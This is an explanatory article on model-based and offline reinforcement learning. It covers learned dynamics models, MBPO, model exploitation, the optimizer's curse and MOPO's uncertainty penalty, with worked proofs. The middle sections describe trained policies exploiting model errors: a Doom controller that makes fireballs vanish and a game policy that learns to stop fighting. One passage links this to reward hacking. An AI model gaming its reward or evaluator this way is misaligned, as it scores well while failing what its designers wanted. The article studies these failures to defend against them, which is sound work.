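# Uncertainty penalties against policies that exploit learned dynamics models

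## What is a learned dynamics model, and how is a policy trained inside one?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. On a real machine, every try takes time, and a bad one can break something. Researchers therefore often use recorded data to train a neural network, called a learned dynamics model, to predict how the machine and its surroundings respond to an action. They then run the trials inside the model instead. Behaviour learned this way tends to exploit the model's mistakes. The main defence is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the reward at simulated steps where the model's prediction looks doubtful.

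Many authors call such a network a world model, though the term now covers much more. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds, and then to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1990 design for combining real experience, a learned model and planning in a single loop. In work descended from Dyna, the term has a narrow sense and means a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action.

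### State, action, reward and return

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, worked with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot told to walk at a given speed. The *state* describes the robot at one instant using 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the position, velocity and torque of each of twelve joints. The *action* is twelve more numbers, a target position for each joint, and the robot receives a new set fifty times a second. A single reading doesn't capture everything that matters, so their model takes in the last 32 readings, which cover 0.64 seconds.

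The *reward* scores each step. Its largest part measures how closely the body's horizontal velocity v matches the commanded velocity c:

r = exp(−‖c − v‖² / 0.25²)

Matching the commanded velocity exactly earns a reward of 1. If the command is 1 metre per second, the reward drops to 0.37 when the robot moves at 0.75 metres per second and to about 0.02 at 0.5. Smaller terms reward turning at the commanded rate and penalise bouncing, tilting, jerky actions, high torque and knees hitting the ground. This reward is close to a standard one. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), which covers several makes of four-legged robot, takes its reward terms from the defaults in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator. These also combine velocity tracking with penalties for wasted energy and rough motion.

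A *policy* is the rule that picks the action. Here it is a small neural network that receives the commanded velocity and most of the state and outputs the twelve joint targets. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If every step gave a reward of 1, the discounted sum would be 1/(1−γ). This number is called the *effective horizon* because it is roughly how many steps of future reward matter to the return. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. With this setting, a reward two seconds away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a fall five seconds away counts for about 8% as much as an immediate fall.

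### Fitting the model

Training a dynamics model starts with a log of *transitions*, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. In their hardware test, Li and colleagues let the ANYmal robot walk for about an hour under an existing policy. It followed random speed commands, and a software check rejected any command likely to take it outside a safe rectangle. At fifty steps a second, an hour gives about 180,000 transitions. The model is then fitted by ordinary supervised learning, taking the state and action as input and predicting the next state.

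Most later work follows the design that Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, put together. Their network predicts the change in the state, which is then added to the current state. For each number in the state it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², in other words a bell curve instead of a single guess. Training minimises, over all recorded outcomes y,

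(μ − y)² / σ² + log σ²

Increasing σ² shrinks the first term and raises the second, so the sum is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error. A network trained this way learns to predict both the average outcome and how noisy each outcome is.

Chua and colleagues then train several such networks, five in their experiments, each on its own version of the data. For each network, they draw N transitions at random with replacement from a log of N, so its training set omits about a third of the log and includes some transitions more than once. This resampling is called the bootstrap and is unrelated to "bootstrapping" in reinforcement learning, which comes up below. The resulting *probabilistic ensemble* is meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty.

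*Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as sensor noise or a foot that sometimes slips on gravel, and more data will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data and would vanish with an unlimited supply. For example, if the log contains no instance of the robot lying on its side, a model has no data on how the robot moves from that position, however regular the physics may be. Each network's σ² estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The spread between the networks' means, called *ensemble disagreement*, estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

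In a toy experiment, Chua and colleagues fitted an ensemble of networks to 2,000 noisy points sampled from two stretches of a sine curve with a gap between them. The networks' predictions were similar near the points, where the data constrained them, and tended to diverge elsewhere. Each network also output a variance, σ², which the training loss doesn't constrain away from the data. The researchers saw it sometimes collapse to zero and sometimes explode there, so they clamped it to the range seen in training. A single network's predicted variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data.

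### Training a policy on short imagined runs

One could use the model to simulate a whole episode from the start of the robot's task, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Such a sequence of simulated steps is called a *rollout*. But errors compound during a rollout. A slightly wrong first state leads to a more wrong second one, and the standard benchmark tasks last 1,000 steps.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, avoided long rollouts with a procedure called model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO, which most of the methods with uncertainty penalties build on. It repeats four steps:

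1. Fit the ensemble to all the real transitions recorded so far.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment and add what happens to the record.
3. Pick a recorded state at random and imagine k steps from it. At each step the policy chooses an action, one randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicts the outcome, and the imagined transition goes into a separate store.
4. Update the policy, along with a value function that rates its prospects, on batches of stored transitions.

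Because rollouts can branch off from any recorded state, many short ones can together cover a long task, and their length k no longer depends on the length of the task. For every real step, Janner and colleagues ran 400 imagined rollouts and updated the policy 20 to 40 times. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they got the best results by increasing k from 1 to 15 during training, but holding it at 1 throughout kept much of the benefit. On a simulated four-legged "ant", MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that uses no model, did after 3 million.

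*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the recorded data determines where the model is accurate and also supplies the states from which rollouts begin. A rollout therefore starts from a state the model was trained on, and the longer it runs, the further the imagined data can drift from the recorded data.

Accounts differ on how much real data goes into step 4. The algorithm printed by Janner and colleagues updates the policy only on imagined transitions. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, describe MBPO as using both real and imagined transitions, and in their own experiments 5% of each batch of 256 transitions was real. The choice seems to matter little. When they ran MBPO with no real transitions in the batches, it did better on six of twelve benchmark datasets and worse on the other six, mostly by margins within the noise.

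### Bootstrapping

A rollout of five steps covers a tenth of a second of ANYmal's walking, while the return looks about two seconds ahead. The *value function* has to supply the rest. Written Q(s, a), it estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Nobody can read the true figure off a five-step fragment, so the training target combines one step of reward with the value function's own estimate for the state that comes next:

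target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Soft actor-critic, which MBPO uses for this step, adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Using one value estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.9 on a step and the value estimate for the next position is 80. The target for the current position is then 0.9 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.1. Over many updates, a reward or a fall comes to affect the value estimates of the states that lead to it.

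Errors spread the same way. If the 80 should have been 70, the current position's target is 9.9 too high, and the targets of earlier positions are also too high, by slightly less at each step back. The targets also shift during training because they come from the network being trained. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in learning values with neural networks. In addition, a′ is the action the policy currently chooses, which may never have been recorded in that state.

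With longer rollouts, policy training relies more on the model and less on the value function's estimate at the end of each rollout. Li and colleagues also start their rollouts from recorded states, but run them for 100 steps, the full effective horizon, on 4,096 imagined robots in parallel. They update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns from fresh runs of the current policy.

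### When no new data will come

Step 2 of MBPO enlarges the dataset and also helps correct the model's errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a kind of movement will go well, and the policy starts to favor it. The next time the policy runs on the real robot, it makes that movement, the log records what happens, and the next refit corrects the model. *Offline reinforcement learning* has no step 2. The algorithm must learn a new policy from a fixed dataset, collected earlier by one or more other policies, without interacting with the environment again, so an error that the model has at the start of training is still there at the end.

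Training offline avoids running a half-trained policy on a robot, a road or a patient. How much this limits the policy depends on the *data support*, the range of states and actions that the dataset covers. ANYmal's hour of walking came from a competent policy and included no falls or collisions, so a model fitted to it has no data on falls. Many offline methods that use no model therefore keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive, since the recorded behaviour is often mediocre and a model may predict well some way beyond it. They also see other advantages in using models offline, because a model learns from every transition, including those that carry no reward, and its training targets are recorded data that stay fixed.

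Researchers mostly compare offline methods on D4RL, a set of benchmarks by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) that *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses. In D4RL's locomotion tasks, three simple simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, must run forward as fast as they can. The "real" environment is MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes motion from hand-written equations, so anyone can easily score a finished policy. Each body has several datasets. *Random* holds a million steps from an untrained policy. *Medium* holds a million steps from a policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early, at about a third of expert performance according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Medium-replay*, which some papers call *mixed*, holds only 100,000 to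 200,000 steps, all those collected while training a policy up to the medium level. *Medium-expert* combines a million steps from an expert policy with a million from a weaker one. The *normalised score* is 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random), where "score" is the total undiscounted reward of an episode, so 0 matches random actions and 100 matches a fully trained soft actor-critic agent. Some policies score below 0 or above 100.

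Yu and colleagues used this scale to measure how MBPO, with no penalty, performs when it cannot interact with the environment. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, it scored 47.3, while soft actor-critic without a model scored −2.4. The medium-expert dataset is about twenty times as large, and half of it comes from an expert, but MBPO scored 9.7 on it, while imitating the recorded actions scored 35.8.

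## Why does a policy find and exploit the model's errors?

The usual explanation for a score like that 9.7 is *model exploitation*, in which the policy earns a high return in the model because of the model's mistakes, but a low one in the real environment. This can happen even if the model's estimates are too low as often as they are too high, because training keeps the policies that score best in the model, and those tend to be the ones whose returns the model overestimates.

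### Selection

Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn a return of exactly 100 in the real environment, and the model estimates each return with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 1,000 such estimates is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the policy with the highest estimate appears to earn about 132. Its true return is still 100, and the overestimate of 32 comes entirely from selecting the highest estimate.

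*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value. In its simplest illustration, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The overestimate keeps growing, though slowly, as the number of candidates increases. By the figures in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of 10 policies in the first example would look worth 115, the best of 100 would look worth 125, and the best of ten billion would look worth 164.

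A policy whose return is overestimated can still be a good choice. If the policies' true returns also varied, with a standard deviation of 10, the winner would appear to be worth about 146 and actually be worth about 123, which is still much better than picking at random. Selection does more harm when the model is less accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose 900 of the policies stay close to the recorded data, are worth 100 each, and have model errors with a standard deviation of only 2. The other 100 go where the model has little data, are worth 60 each, and have errors with a standard deviation of 30. The best of the 900 will look worth about 106 and the best of the 100 about 135, so the winner is a policy worth 60.

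Real training adjusts the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the predicted return, rather than choosing from a list of candidates. The predicted return is the true return plus the model's error, so a step can raise it by raising either one. Similar policies also share much of their error, so the number 132 is an illustration, not a forecast. But if the model's error grows steadily in some direction, training will move the policy in that direction just as it would for a real improvement.

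### Compounding

Errors also compound during a rollout, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on how far this can go. Suppose the model's error on a single step is never more than ε. Suppose also that if two states are a distance d apart, the same action leaves them at most L·d apart one step later. Then after k steps

error ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

If ε is 0.01 and L is 0.9, differences shrink by themselves and the error never exceeds 0.1. If L is 1, the limit on the error rises by 0.01 a step, to 0.15 after 15 steps and 1 after 100. If L is 1.1, the limit is 0.32 after 15 steps and nearly 1,400 after 100, which is too high to be useful in practice. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that values of L above 1 are normal in tasks with a lot of physical contact. A foot that lands a centimetre further out may slip instead of holding, and from then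 on the two trajectories have little in common.

The bound is a worst case, and measured errors don't always come near it. *SmallWorlds* (2025) ran several world models forward on simple physical tasks. One model, MoSim, was fairly accurate over a few steps, but its error then grew exponentially. The errors of three other models changed much less with rollout length. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

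The bound also compares the model with reality under one fixed sequence of actions. A policy chooses its actions based on the state, so once the imagined state drifts from the real one, the actions change too. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting error in the return. Their bound is tighter if the policy's actions, the learned model's predictions and the reward all change little when the state changes slightly.

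More importantly, ε has to hold at every state that the rollout visits. Fitting the model makes its error small on the recorded data but does not limit it elsewhere. A rollout can leave the data support because its errors have added up, or because the policy chooses actions that are not in the data. The model's errors can be large there, and training favours the departures for which the model predicts a high reward. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated values back to the states that lead there.

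### From a falling pole to a learned game

Control engineers met this problem long before deep learning. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider simulated the task of moving a cart quickly to a target without dropping a pole balanced on it. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points from a simple controller that had stayed near the target, then computed the best plan assuming the model was correct. The plan worked from 12 units away but failed from further out. Schneider traced the failure to the planned path, which was the best according to the model but ran far outside the region of the data.

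A second planner used the same 50 points but judged each action by the whole spread of outcomes the model allowed, with a cost of a million for dropping the pole. It moved the cart very cautiously and brought it in safely from 17 units away, at a cost of 12,393. Schneider added the new data and repeated the process twice. The cost fell to 6,270, and the pole never dropped.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, called the problem *model bias*, meaning that a method assumes its learned model is close enough to reality. Many different functions fit a small dataset equally well. If the method picks one of them, its predictions outside the data are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence". PILCO instead keeps a probability distribution over the functions that fit, and includes that uncertainty when it predicts how well a policy will perform. It learned to swing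 up and balance a pole on a real cart after 17.5 seconds of experience.

A policy can actively exploit a model's bias, as Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 random games of a Doom video game scenario in which monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. From the recordings they trained networks to compress each frame into 64 numbers, to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and to predict whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game.

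In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. Movement has no such effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could also read the model's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that disturbed the predictions.

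Their remedy was noise. The model outputs a probability distribution for the next frame, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it samples from that distribution. For each temperature, they trained a controller in the learned game and then let it play the real one 100 times:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
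| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the model but slightly below a random policy in the real game, where a random policy scores 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. More noise than that made the learned game too hard for the controller to learn much from it.

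The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At a temperature of 0.1, the model always sampled the most likely kind of future, so the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The policy benefited from this error without having to find it. Raising the temperature is also a limited remedy, because it adds the same noise everywhere, whether or not the model is accurate at that point. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game, which offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow.

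Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) explained in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* why the usual cures for overfitting don't help. Testing the model's predictions on held-out data doesn't solve the problem, because that data comes from the same places as the training data, while policy training moves towards places where data is scarce. Testing the policy from new starting states doesn't solve it either, because the same model scores the policy and tends to repeat its mistakes. When they trained with a single model on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the predicted return rose by the end of a round of policy training while the real return fell.

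They replaced the single model with an ensemble and let a randomly chosen member predict each imagined step, as MBPO also does. They stopped a round of training when fewer than 70% of the members predicted that the policy was still improving. Real performance rose as they went from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Ant. When they instead used the average or the median of the members' predictions, performance on HalfCheetah dropped again late in training. An average of several models is itself one fixed model, and a policy can overfit to it.

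Kurutach and colleagues wrote of policies that "exploit" regions with too little data. The phrase "model exploitation" came later, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which traces it to Ha and Schmidhuber and the MBPO paper. In Schneider's title, the word refers instead to the engineer's use of the uncertainty estimates.

A case from October 2026 suggests how hard exploitation can be to notice. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes, then trained policies on imagined stretches of 1,400 time steps. After every update, the policy also played 60 real games from the side of the map that the game favours. Its wins repeatedly climbed to about 30, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During one of these collapses, the reward inside the model correlated with real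 wins at only 0.23, and no other quantity Kieto tracked inside the model had a correlation stronger than 0.37, positive or negative. The cause was easy to see in the real games, where kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much experience for playing safe, and the reward penalised deaths, so avoiding fights looked good. Kieto did not track any estimate of the model's uncertainty, so it remains unknown whether one would have given a warning.

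Kieto's model predicted about the right number of falling towers on the games it was trained on, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. Retraining the model on the policy's own games reduced this ratio to 1.16. To measure how much retraining helped, Kieto froze both versions and trained policies in each from the same starting point. Policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of real games, and those trained in the retrained model won 58.2%. The final policy had done its later training in retrained versions, so a policy learning to exploit the old model can't explain all of that model's error on the final policy's games. Some of the error arose because the policy played differently from the recorded games.

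### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the idea into a definition. Write J(π) for the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the return that the learned model predicts. The model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, π is really better but π′ looks better in the model. An example of exploitation is preferring a policy worth 60 to one worth 100. Only the order matters, so a model that overrates every policy by 50 is harmless under this definition. The 1,000 equally good policies aren't a case of exploitation either, since none of them is worse than another.

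The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. It covers any policy set that *contains an open subset*, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is also in the set. On such a set, a learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or all the policies have the same return in either the model or reality.

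The argument compares two gradients at each policy, the direction of change that raises the true return fastest and the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. If they differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. A small step along that change and a small step against it give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. The model can avoid this only if the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. But a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement throughout a small region implies agreement everywhere. The model must then rank all policies correctly.

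The theorem still holds if the set includes only policies within some fixed margin of the best achievable return, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, so the reversals aren't limited to absurd policies that training would never produce. It is less clear whether the theorem covers small neural networks. In an environment with a great many states, a small network has too few parameters to adjust its behaviour in each state separately, so the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open subset. The first half of the argument still applies to the network's parameters, though, and two gradients will rarely line up exactly.

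The definition copies one for *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the reward a designer wrote down but badly on what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares two reward functions in a fixed environment and proves the corresponding theorem for policy sets that contain an open subset. Its proof doesn't carry over to models because a policy's return is linear in the reward function but nonlinear in the transition probabilities, each of which affects where the policy goes next. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead proves a theorem about any two ways of scoring policies, and both results follow from it.

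The two failures are still not equivalent. If a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some false reward function ranks them the same way in the real environment. But a false reward function can also produce wrong rankings that no error in the dynamics could. Suppose the reward is 1 for pressing a green button and 0 for pressing a red one, and one policy always presses green while the other always presses red. A false reward function that favors red reverses their ranking, but no error in the dynamics can, because the return doesn't depend on what the buttons do.

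A natural way to try to prevent this exploitation is to choose only among a finite list of policies, such as a few dozen saved versions. This helps with reward functions. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any reward function has a different one that never reverses its ranking of a finite list. There is no such general guarantee for models. The counterexample has two states and two actions, with one correct action in each state. One policy always acts correctly, another never does, and a third is correct in only one of the states. Every possible model ranks these three in the same, true order, so the list has no imperfect but safe model only because no model gets the ranking wrong. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee without showing that short lists are dangerous. Nobody has yet found conditions that would distinguish a safe list from an unsafe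 one.

Developers also choose from a short list when they use a world model to compare robot policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran several saved versions of one policy in different world models and in a physics simulator, from matching starting positions. Two of the world models overestimated how often the policies succeeded, most of all for the weaker versions. This narrowed the gaps between good and bad policies, so a smaller error could reverse their ranking. *GroundedDream* suggests that one cause is training data consisting mainly of successful attempts, from which a model learns little about how a task fails.

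### How long a horizon is safe?

Since some reversals are unavoidable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when all of them must be small. It calls a model ε-exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies and both gaps, the true one and the predicted one, are larger than ε. (This ε is a tolerance for lost return and has nothing to do with the one-step error above.) Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the *total variation* error, the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. Then no reversal can be larger than ε as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

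H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If the tolerance ε is 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, and the error δ is 0.01, then the square root is √400 = 20 and H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

To keep the same tolerance over ANYmal's horizon of 100 steps, δ would have to be about 0.0001. If δ stays at 0.01, the theorem rules out only reversals larger than about 50, which is about half the highest possible return of 100. The formula can't be tightened in general, because there is a two-state environment in which the reversal is exactly as large as the formula allows.

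For a model fitted to a fixed dataset, the difficulty is that δ is the error at the worst state and action anywhere, including those the dataset never covers. A model can be nearly perfect on its data and still have a δ close to 1 because of one unrecorded situation. As δ approaches 1, the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, which here is two steps. Total variation is also a strict measure for robots, whose states are continuous. If the true next position is certain and the model predicts a slightly different one with equal certainty, δ is already 1.

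The theorems don't show that reversals are large in practice. The two policies in the proof differ by an arbitrarily small step, so their returns may be almost equal. In two small exploitable examples with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The example with the smaller reversal had the less accurate model. A third model misplaced up to 14% of the probability and still ranked the policies correctly.

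The theorems also do not show that training will find the reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found its two examples by searching through random transition tables, and it trained no policy in either. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the predicted and actual returns stayed close on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, even though the method should be prone to exploitation because it adjusts its planned actions directly to maximise the predicted return. *Dream-MPC* says the returns probably stayed close because the method looks only a short way ahead and makes a new plan from the real state after every step. When a policy trains offline, by contrast, no real observation corrects a rollout once it has begun.

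## How does subtracting uncertainty from the reward protect the policy?

An offline method can't collect the data that would correct its model, but it can lower the predicted return wherever the model may be wrong. Yu and colleagues worked out how much to subtract. Their method, model-based offline policy optimisation, or MOPO, follows MBPO but replaces the reward r of each imagined step with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

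Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model is for that state and action, and the weight λ sets how much that uncertainty reduces the reward. The formula has become standard, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the generic penalty for offline learning with a model. A proof shows that, for a suitable u and λ, no policy has a higher return in the penalised model than in the real environment, so a high penalised return guarantees a high real return.

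### From one wrong step to a wrong return

The proof begins with a thought experiment. Run a policy for j steps in the learned model, then switch to the real environment for the rest of the episode, and call the expected return W_j. With j = 0, every step is real, so W₀ is the true return. As j grows, W_j approaches the return that the model predicts. The gap between the predicted and the true return is therefore

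(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

because everything in between cancels. Each bracket compares two runs that differ in a single transition. Both runs spend the first j steps in the model. Then the model produces the next state in one run and reality produces it in the other, and from there both continue in the real environment. Write V(s) for the true value of a state, meaning the return the policy would really earn from there on. The effect of that one transition is

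G(s, a) = average V of the model's next state − average V of the real next state

and adding up the brackets gives

predicted return − true return = γ · (G₀ + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + …)

where G₀, G₁ and so on are the average values of G at successive steps of a rollout in the model. This is the *telescoping lemma*.

For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it begins upright and nothing after a fall. It falls on 1% of steps, but the model never predicts a fall. With γ at 0.99, the model predicts a return of 100, while the true return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. At each imagined step, the model's next state is upright and worth 50.25. The real next state is worth 1% less on average, so G is about 0.5025. The lemma gives a gap of 0.99 × 0.5025 × 100 = 49.75, which is the difference between 100 and 50.25.

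Yu and colleagues adapted the lemma from *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018). The earlier version sums the errors over the states that the policy visits in the real environment and uses the learned model's value function. That suited Luo and colleagues because their algorithm kept collecting real data. An offline method can generate only imagined states, so Yu and colleagues sum over those. As a result, their version contains the true value function V, which is unknown.

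### From error to penalty

If G were known, subtracting γG from the reward of each imagined step would turn the predicted return into the true one. Yu and colleagues instead subtract something at least as large. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let D(s, a) be the total variation error for that state and action, the share of probability that the model misplaces. At worst, the model moves that share from states worth nothing to states worth the maximum, or the other way round, so

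|G(s, a)| ≤ D(s, a) / (1−γ)

D is unknown too. The proof therefore assumes a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as D for every state and action, which Yu and colleagues call an *admissible error estimator*. With λ = γ/(1−γ), the penalty λu at any step is then at least γ|G|, and summing over the rollout gives

true return ≥ penalised return

No policy's penalised return exceeds its true return, even if training has pushed the policy into a region where the model is badly wrong. Exploiting a model error can raise the predicted return, but the penalty on those steps is at least as large as anything the error could add. Because the bound holds for every policy at once, it also holds for the one with the highest penalised return, so that policy's return is not overestimated even when it is picked from many candidates.

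Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that, unlike total variation, accounts for how far off a prediction is. It assumes that V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. For a deterministic model and environment, the error is then the distance between the predicted and true next states, and λ becomes γL. If each metre a robot moves changes V by at most 20, a prediction that is a centimetre off can distort V by at most 0.2.

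The assumption is much stronger, though, and Yu and colleagues call it "generally impossible to verify" in their setting. It fails when a tiny difference determines whether a foot slips. Unless something is already known about the task, they prefer total variation because it requires only that rewards be bounded.

### What the theorem guarantees

A lower bound alone isn't worth much, since a penalty of a million per step would also give one. The main theorem limits how much return the penalty can cost. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the imagined rollouts of a policy π, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then for every policy π,

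true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λ · U(π)

In words, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

By the lower bound, the true return of π̂ is at least its penalised return. This is at least the penalised return of π, because π̂ has the highest penalised return. The penalised return of π is its predicted return minus λU(π), and its predicted return may be up to λU(π) below its true return. The true return of π̂ is therefore at least the true return of π minus 2λU(π).

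Suppose γ is 0.99, so 2λ is 198, and consider three policies:

| True return | U(π) | Guaranteed return of π̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 56.0 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 70.2 |
| 98 | 0.30 | 38.6 |

Since the theorem applies to all three, the learned policy must earn at least 70.2. The best compromise between return and risk sets the guarantee, so nobody has to decide in advance how far from the data the policy may go. The policy that collected the data is also a candidate, and the model should be fairly accurate where that policy goes, so Yu and colleagues expect the learned policy to do at least about as well.

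Without a penalty, the same reasoning gives a weaker result:

true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − λU(π) − λU(π̂)

The last term depends on which states and actions the learned policy visits, and an unpenalised policy tends to visit those where the model overestimates its return. With the penalty, the model has to be accurate only for the states and actions that one good policy visits.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee of this form, bounding the shortfall by twice the penalty accumulated along an optimal trajectory. Where its method flags the model as unreliable, it sets the penalty to the largest possible value of a state, which is certain to be enough.

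### How loose is the weight in the theory?

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, λ is 0.99/0.01 = 99. A total variation error of 1% therefore subtracts 0.99 per step, almost all of the reward for a perfect step. The robot that falls on 1% of steps is left with a reward of 0.01 per step, so its penalised return is 1, although its true return is 50.25. MOPO with this weight would select a policy with a true return of 5 over this one if the model were perfect in the region that policy visits.

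Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain where much of the slack comes from. The *simulation lemma* is the classic bound on how much a model can misjudge a policy's return, and for this example it gives the same 99 as the penalties do. Its usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until the misplaced total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. That share shrinks by at most 1% of itself per step and never falls below zero. For a total variation error D everywhere and a correct reward function, the largest possible gap is

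1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−D))

which is 49.75 in the example. The falling robot reaches this limit exactly, and Lobel and Parr use the same two-state construction, with the model and reality swapped, to prove that no smaller general bound exists.

So when the error is 1%, the theory's penalty is about twice as large as the worst case requires. For smaller errors, it is close to what the worst case requires. At an error of 0.01%, the largest possible gap is 0.98, and the classic formula gives 0.99. Luo and colleagues likewise say that the factor γ/(1−γ) in their bound may not be tight for real problems but is "inevitable in the worst-case". A better proof therefore can't reduce λ from 99 to about 1 for all environments. Lowering it that far requires an assumption about the value function, such as the one about distance.

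### The algorithm

For the benchmarks, Yu and colleagues ran a version of MOPO that follows MBPO's procedure but fits the ensemble only once and never collects new data. They trained seven probabilistic networks and kept the five that predicted 1,000 held-out transitions best. Rollouts last one or five steps, and the algorithm subtracts λu from each predicted reward before storing the imagined transition.

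Each network predicts a standard deviation for every number in the next state and for the reward. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a single figure for that network, so standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.3. The estimator u is the largest of these figures in the ensemble. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that the maximum is taken over all seven networks, even though only five are used to make predictions.

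A penalty also affects earlier steps through the value function. In the earlier bootstrapping example, with a reward of 0.9 and a next position valued at 80, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the training target from 80.1 to 79.6. This reduction then spreads back to earlier states, so the policy can learn to turn away early.

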